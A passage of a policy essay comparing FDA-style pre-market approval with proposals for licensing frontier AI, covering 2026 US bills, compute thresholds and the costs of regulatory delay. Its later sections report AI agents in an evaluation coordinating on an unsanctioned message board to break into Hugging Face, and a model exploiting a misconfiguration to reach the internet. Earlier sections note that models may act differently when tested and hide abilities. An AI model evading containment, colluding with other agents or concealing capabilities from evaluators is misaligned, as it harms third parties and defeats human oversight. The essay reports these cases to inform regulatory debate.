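If harmful events happen at a constant average rate λ, and their costs come from one distribution and do not depend on when or how often the events happen, the expected harm over a period *t* is λ*t* multiplied by the average cost. An insurer can estimate the rate and average cost of car crashes from past claims. If a drug may damage the liver, doctors can detect the damage and know what it tends to lead to. There is little basis for estimating either the rate or the average cost for a frontier model that might help someone make a pathogen.

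Even after a system passes extensive testing, its expected cost could be high if a single failure could be extremely costly. Suppose a developer runs three million independent trials, representative of real use, without a harmful event. The developer can then be 95% confident that such events happen less than about once in a million uses. With that limit, the expected cost per use is below a tenth of a cent if each event costs $1,000, but it could be nearly $1,000 if each event costs $1 billion.

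The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter thinks the uncertainty about AI may be worse, because nobody can complete the list. He points out that ordinary statistics requires separate events whose probabilities add up. A regulator could complete the list with an "anything else" category, but would have no data to estimate its probability. Tutt's driving standard avoids the problem by counting deaths and injuries, which are already known harms.

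Developers look for unknown harms by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators give banks. Both are limited because testers mostly try what they can imagine. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, an advanced model might also learn in training to behave well in tests and differently in use.

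Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models write detailed accounts of disasters that have not happened, such as algorithms taking over a power grid. He defends it by noting that pharmacologists described poisonings before they could analyse them statistically, but warns that one imagined apocalypse should not by itself justify the strictest rule. The method could identify more possible harms, but it would do little to establish how likely they are.

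### Risks that spread

A model that never reaches the market can still do harm if someone steals its weights, whereas a drug that fails its trials normally goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for running the data centres that hold the models. Tutt's agency would require approval only before release, which is too late to prevent theft from the laboratory. That timing works better for driving software, because a thief would need vehicles to do much harm with it.

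A country that refuses a drug largely protects its own patients, whatever its neighbours do, but a dangerous AI model built under lax rules abroad could cause harm everywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum standards would be far more important for AI than for drugs. They cite one encouraging precedent from Europe, where drug regulation was once looser than in America but became stricter instead of lowering American standards.

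Enforcement is hard even with drugs. For the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies five years after approval. AI developers disclose less than drug companies or banks, and the firm that deploys a model may lack the access needed to test it properly.

### What Carpenter and Ezell would keep

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but they do not rule it out. Training frontier models takes so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect it, and the cost may keep the number of developers manageable. They also point out that the government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale decades before it could veto new ones, and that pharmacology and statistics developed in the meantime. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration, incident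 reports and shared tests, and learn from them.

They cite the FDA's use of surrogate endpoints as an example of such learning. In some fields, the agency approves most or all new drugs based on measurements such as tumour growth, without waiting for data on deaths. A dangerous-capability evaluation, of the kind Altman had proposed, is a similar surrogate. But researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, while there have been no AI catastrophes to check the evaluations against.

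Learning gradually also works only if early mistakes are survivable. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe harms could be hard to recover from, and that this may justify stricter rules from the start. Much of their disagreement with advocates of early licensing seems to be about how likely such a harm is to occur before regulators have had time to learn.

### A licence for dangerous capabilities

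In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues treat licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. According to Carpenter, they wanted mechanisms to set those standards, show regulators what developers were doing, and ensure compliance. In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, they describe a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, "and potentially to develop it as well". They point to the same four licensed industries, including drug manufacturing, that Altman had listed in his written answers to senators.

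Their regulated class consists of highly capable foundation models that "could exhibit dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. They define the class by capability rather than opacity because they worry about what a model might enable people to do, including things its developer did not expect. This approach suits a general-purpose product better than Tutt's scale does, but it has the same timing problem as Altman's proposal, because officials must be able to decide who needs a development licence before there is a model to test.

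### The whole life of a product

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew a broader lesson from the FDA in *Safe before Sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They applied it to foundation models as a class, so whether a model is covered depends on its type, not on predictions of how any one buyer will use it. In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, they praise FDA oversight that runs "from pre-design through to post-market monitoring".

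Tutt focused mainly on the FDA's role in approving products before sale. Stein and Dunlop, whom Salvador cites on these points, stress that FDA officials can inspect a company's data, processes and systems at will, and that companies must report failures to a central registry. Officials also review new evidence on approved drugs every six to twelve months. For AI, Stein and Dunlop wanted regulators to be able to demand evidence from both developers and the firms that deploy their models. Salvador found many useful recommendations in their report but no detailed approval process, so he set out to supply one.

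Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also favours audits and monitoring after release. But in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, she acknowledges drawbacks to copying the agency. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold after inflation. She partly blames regulators who suffer politically for approving a bad drug and have little incentive to take risks. She also worries that small companies that can't afford the process come to depend on large ones.

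### The gates in "Certified Safe"

Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, based his process mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. An aircraft maker agrees with the agency on detailed requirements, then tests prototypes against them. In his version, a "Federal AI Administration" would supervise a model through five phases.

| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator must accept |
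|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Plans the model and consults the regulator | A report on how much computing power training will use |
| Before training | Describes the model, predicts its abilities, and sets out safety and security measures | The application to train |
| Training | Trains the model and tests it at intervals | A list of requirements for release, a plan of experiments and the final model |
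| Showing compliance | Runs the experiments and argues that the model meets each requirement | The evidence, before it sets the terms of deployment |
| After deployment | Reports incidents and helps to repeat tests | No further gate, but it can suspend or revoke the certificate |

The process would cover models whose developers plan to use more than 10^26 operations in training. Salvador chose computing power because it tends to rise with risk, and because officials can estimate it before work begins and verify it later, none of which is true of opacity. Altman had expected any such limit to change as algorithms improved, and Salvador gives the example of a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. His regulator could therefore move the threshold and examine unusual designs that fall below it.

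His most original idea is to make developers predict what a model will be able to do at several points during training. If the measured abilities fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its forecast and perhaps strengthen security. If a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through, officials could halt training. This gives the regulator something to check before the model is finished and gives developers a reason to forecast carefully.

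Before release, officials would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. Salvador also covers updates, which Tutt had left open. A company that fine-tunes a released model to fix a safety problem would notify the regulator and, for significant changes, repeat some of the tests while the model stayed on the market.

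Salvador's process lacks a list of requirements. The FAA can require that an aircraft's emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador wants similarly specific rules for AI but does not draft them, and he counts their absence among the main obstacles. His process sets out when officials should decide but not yet what evidence would justify approval, which is the weakness Carpenter and Ezell identified.

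He also relies heavily on the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the time he wrote. That figure excludes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified, which killed 346 people in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. His assumption that developers release a new generation every year or two is also out of date. By 2026 the leading companies were releasing new models within months of each other, which would leave officials much less time for each.

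Salvador recommends several steps before approval begins. The urgent ones are to improve evaluations, define when a model is ready for release, and track large-scale computing. The government should also find ways to reduce delays, protect whistleblowers, look for a better filter than computing power, and secure the regulator's own information. Under any regulatory regime, he advises the government to cover development as well as use, consider at least a weak approval gate, and compare models' predicted abilities with their measured ones. He allows that the first version might require approval only before release, as Tutt's proposal did, and add approval before training once theft became a greater danger.

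### The safety campaigners' version

In an open letter, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the two groups backed tiered federal licensing with much the same scope as the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants much tighter control. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

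- A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold, and would have to submit plans for managing risks and shutting the system down.
- Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 operations a second, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers.
- A company building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, and would have to declare the purposes and sectors it is for.

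The data-centre limit is very low. About a hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach it, but they would need more than three years to train a model at the 10^25 threshold. Such a low limit could catch a developer who splits one project among many sites, but it would also cover many sites that never train a frontier model.

ControlAI uses computing power to decide who needs a licence, but it would ban some capabilities even in models below the thresholds. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their assigned environments, or improve other AI systems. The last ban covers roughly what Tutt called Type 4, systems he would have let an agency examine. By late 2026, this ban would have outlawed ordinary work at the leading laboratories. The rule on safety cases appears to contain a drafting error. It forbids a system "unless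 a robust safety case cannot be made", which is presumably the reverse of what ControlAI meant.

ControlAI would prefer to give these powers to an independent agency under a bipartisan commission. The agency could draw its funding from fees on the companies it regulates, as the FDA partly does. A separate board of experts could order dangerous models shut down. ControlAI does not address state law. Salvador thought approval would probably fail if each state ran its own system, and so called for federal legislation.

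The application licence restores something close to Tutt's approval for a specific use. ControlAI included it to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow purpose. The licence would work well for a program that reads X-rays or screens job applicants, but a company selling a general assistant would still have no short list of purposes to declare.

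## Federal proposals of 2026 for approval before release

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced AI models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded that President Trump would go on empowering "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article from Out of Control that opposes the idea, quotes both officials and interprets Wiles's response as a quiet retreat.

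The policy that followed was nominally voluntary. In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By late July, officials were reportedly close to a final framework for the review. But Hess noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether companies could really decline.

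In practice the review may work more like a licence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also reported that the White House's SI Force, an AI task force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Informal pressure can hold back a model as effectively as a statute, but a statute could also specify what evidence the company needs and give it a way to challenge a refusal.

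Outside government, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, also called for FDA-style approval in October 2026.

### How Congress moved on state law

Tutt wanted a federal authority that states could not undercut. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the main House proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would also have put federal law above some state laws, for three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, said Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

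The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It limited preemption to three functions and left states free to regulate deployment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, still praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Tutt had likewise complained of a checkerboard of state rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

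In September senators discussed a different bargain, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block models and would override state AI laws. A coalition that ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies objected within days. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition urged the Senate not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

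By December the three most serious bills all left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Federal approval before release would go further, so the immediate effect of keeping those laws might be small. The change would matter more if a state later added its own approval process, which Tutt and Salvador both wanted to avoid. But state law would give the public some protection if the federal regulator turned out to be weak or captured.

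### Three bills, one regulator

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on whether a developer must wait for permission and on who does the testing.

| Question | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | An advanced AI model | A frontier model | A frontier model; the July version drew the line at 10^26 training operations |
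| When does a developer need permission? | Before release | Government tests come before internal or external deployment, and the commerce secretary can block release | No licence, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| What must the developer prove? | Enough to win approval, with independent organisations doing the testing | That the model meets government safety standards | No binding federal safety standard; independent organisations check the developer |
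| Who decides? | The new regulator | The commerce secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | The new regulator |
| Does it override stronger state laws? | No | No | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican | Revised by Trahan, without Obernolte as a sponsor |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to Tutt's proposal. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it as part of a package on frontier AI, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could keep a model off the market by withholding approval. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to act to block the model. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, for example when tests can't settle whether a model would help someone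 build a weapon. A licensing agency can then wait for better evidence, while an agency that can only block models has to justify a ban.

The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not make clear when its licence would apply. MONITOR's licence applies at release, later than the licence to build that Altman suggested. Schiff may also want earlier oversight, since the announcement promises oversight of AI development as well. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, in September, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that the law should require them.

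MONITOR and FRONTIER both leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private testers because adequate tests do not exist yet. Test developers such as METR and Apollo Research are small and depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed industry could attract the money and talent to build better tests. But the article concedes that nobody can say when a model has had enough testing to be called safe. This is a problem for MONITOR, because a regulator without an agreed standard of evidence could approve or refuse almost any model. Carpenter and Ezell had this difficulty in mind when they doubted that AI was ready for approval regulation.

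Hashim and colleagues do not discuss whether MONITOR's regulator could withdraw a licence, or when an updated model would need a new one. FRONTIER's July version partly answers the second question by counting both the original training run and any later "substantial modification" towards its threshold, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold, but a substantial modification using another 2 × 10^25 would bring it above. A small change would not bring the model above the threshold, even if it uncovered a dangerous ability.

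FRONTIER also sorts developers into tiers by their spending on AI over the previous 36 months. In the July version, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases. The tiers reflect a company's resources rather than the danger of its models. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the July version "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power added.

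Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

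SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could use these powers to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks what a ban on self-improvement would cover, and whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. A limit on the rate of progress avoids that question, but officials would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

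SAFE's emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of its rules would take 18 months to come into force. A company that releases a major model every four months would release four in that time. None of the three bills is law, and any that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Classifying models by hazard

The Future of Life Institute published its own model law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* by Hamza Chaudhry, on 4 December. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that pose serious risks, and would ban the most dangerous systems. The institute is concerned about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control. No evidence of safety would get a banned system approved, whereas Tutt's agency could have approved even the riskiest algorithm if its developer proved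 it safe. The institute's summary does not name the agency that would decide, address state law, or describe duties after release.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a document of November 2026, sets hazard levels and requires safeguards at each one. Tutt's scale graded opacity and then intelligence, and attached no duties to any level. Hazard levels can also distinguish two models that are equally hard to explain but not equally dangerous. Assigning them depends on dangerous-capability evaluations, whereas officials can tell that a large neural network is opaque without running it. A model that hides an ability during testing could therefore be assigned too low a hazard level.

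### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The harm happened during testing. Tutt's approval requirement, the White House's 30-day review and MONITOR's licence would not have prevented it because they apply only at release. SAFE and the Future of Life Institute's model law apply earlier, requiring testing before internal use. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September had also asked for this, citing models that escaped human oversight.

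Even testing before internal use leaves a gap, because testing a model requires running it. The break-in most clearly supports a rule on how to contain models during training and testing. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals and supports concrete requirements. In September another internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. The legal controls on drug trials that followed thalidomide are a precedent for containment rules.

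Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a different remedy, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack. A shutdown order could limit an attack in progress, but only after someone had noticed it.

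### The cost of delay

The Out of Control article, which continues the argument of R Street's 2023 paper against licensing, says that an FDA for AI would lead to deaths. Its main example is propranolol, a beta blocker. The FDA approved the drug in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Like Javorsky, it attributes the FDA's caution to officials' incentives, since hardly anyone blames them for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented.

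This is a serious objection to any agency with a veto, and AI could make the problem worse. Doctors could still prescribe propranolol off-label during the ten-year wait for approval of its further uses, but delaying a general-purpose model would hold back all its uses at once, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws.

The comparison of timescales is less convincing. The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, including laboratory research and clinical trials as well as the FDA's review. A 30-day review would take about 8% of a year.

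Whether that is worth it depends on how much the review reduces the risk. Let *B* be the extra benefit per month of the new model over the models people already have, *d* the delay in months, *H* the cost of a catastrophe, and *p* the reduction in its probability that the review achieves. The review is worthwhile if

*pH* > *dB*

If the new model would add $10 billion of benefit a month and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a one-month review would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point to justify the delay. A one-year review would have to reduce it by more than twelve. The objection is therefore much stronger against a slow agency than a fast one. But nobody has a reliable figure for *p*, and a review whose tests miss the danger would delay the benefits without reducing the risk.

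The drug comparison also obscures a difference in who bears the risk. In 1988 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA for access to experimental treatments, and the patients were asking to take the risk themselves. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Perhaps the best reason to accept some delay is that people outside a transaction have a stronger claim to protection than a buyer who understands the danger.

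A deadline for reviews could limit delays, but it could also let a developer release a model without review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and a developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every model on time.

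Out of Control repeats R Street's warning that licensing favours large companies, and adds that requiring approval for a system that generates speech may be an unconstitutional prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it happens). A licence based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would probably be easier to defend than one based on the opinions it expresses. The paper supports voluntary testing, shared information and a rapid response to specific threats instead of licensing.

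### A regulator paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a regulator on 14 July 2026 modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

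Participation in Hassabis's scheme would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. It would then be a form of pre-market approval, differing from an FDA mainly in who funds the regulator and employs its staff. An industry-funded body might more easily match the salaries of AI companies, which now have much of the relevant expertise.

Industry money also creates a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations article and Lorica both cite the credit-rating agencies, which gave high grades to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis while taking fees from the banks that issued them. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones to protect its independence, but people still worry that the public governors will develop conflicts too. The FDA also takes fees from the companies it regulates, but the industry has no seats on a board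 that runs it.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes funding standard-setting separately from testing. AI companies could pay for shared test equipment, but only neutral sources would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". The article also identifies two problems that FINRA never faced. Test results could be national security secrets, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies.

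Lorica would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail. The verification organisations in MONITOR and FRONTIER could face the same pressure as the rating agencies if developers choose and pay them. SAFE's government evaluators would be better protected from that pressure, but Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the models.
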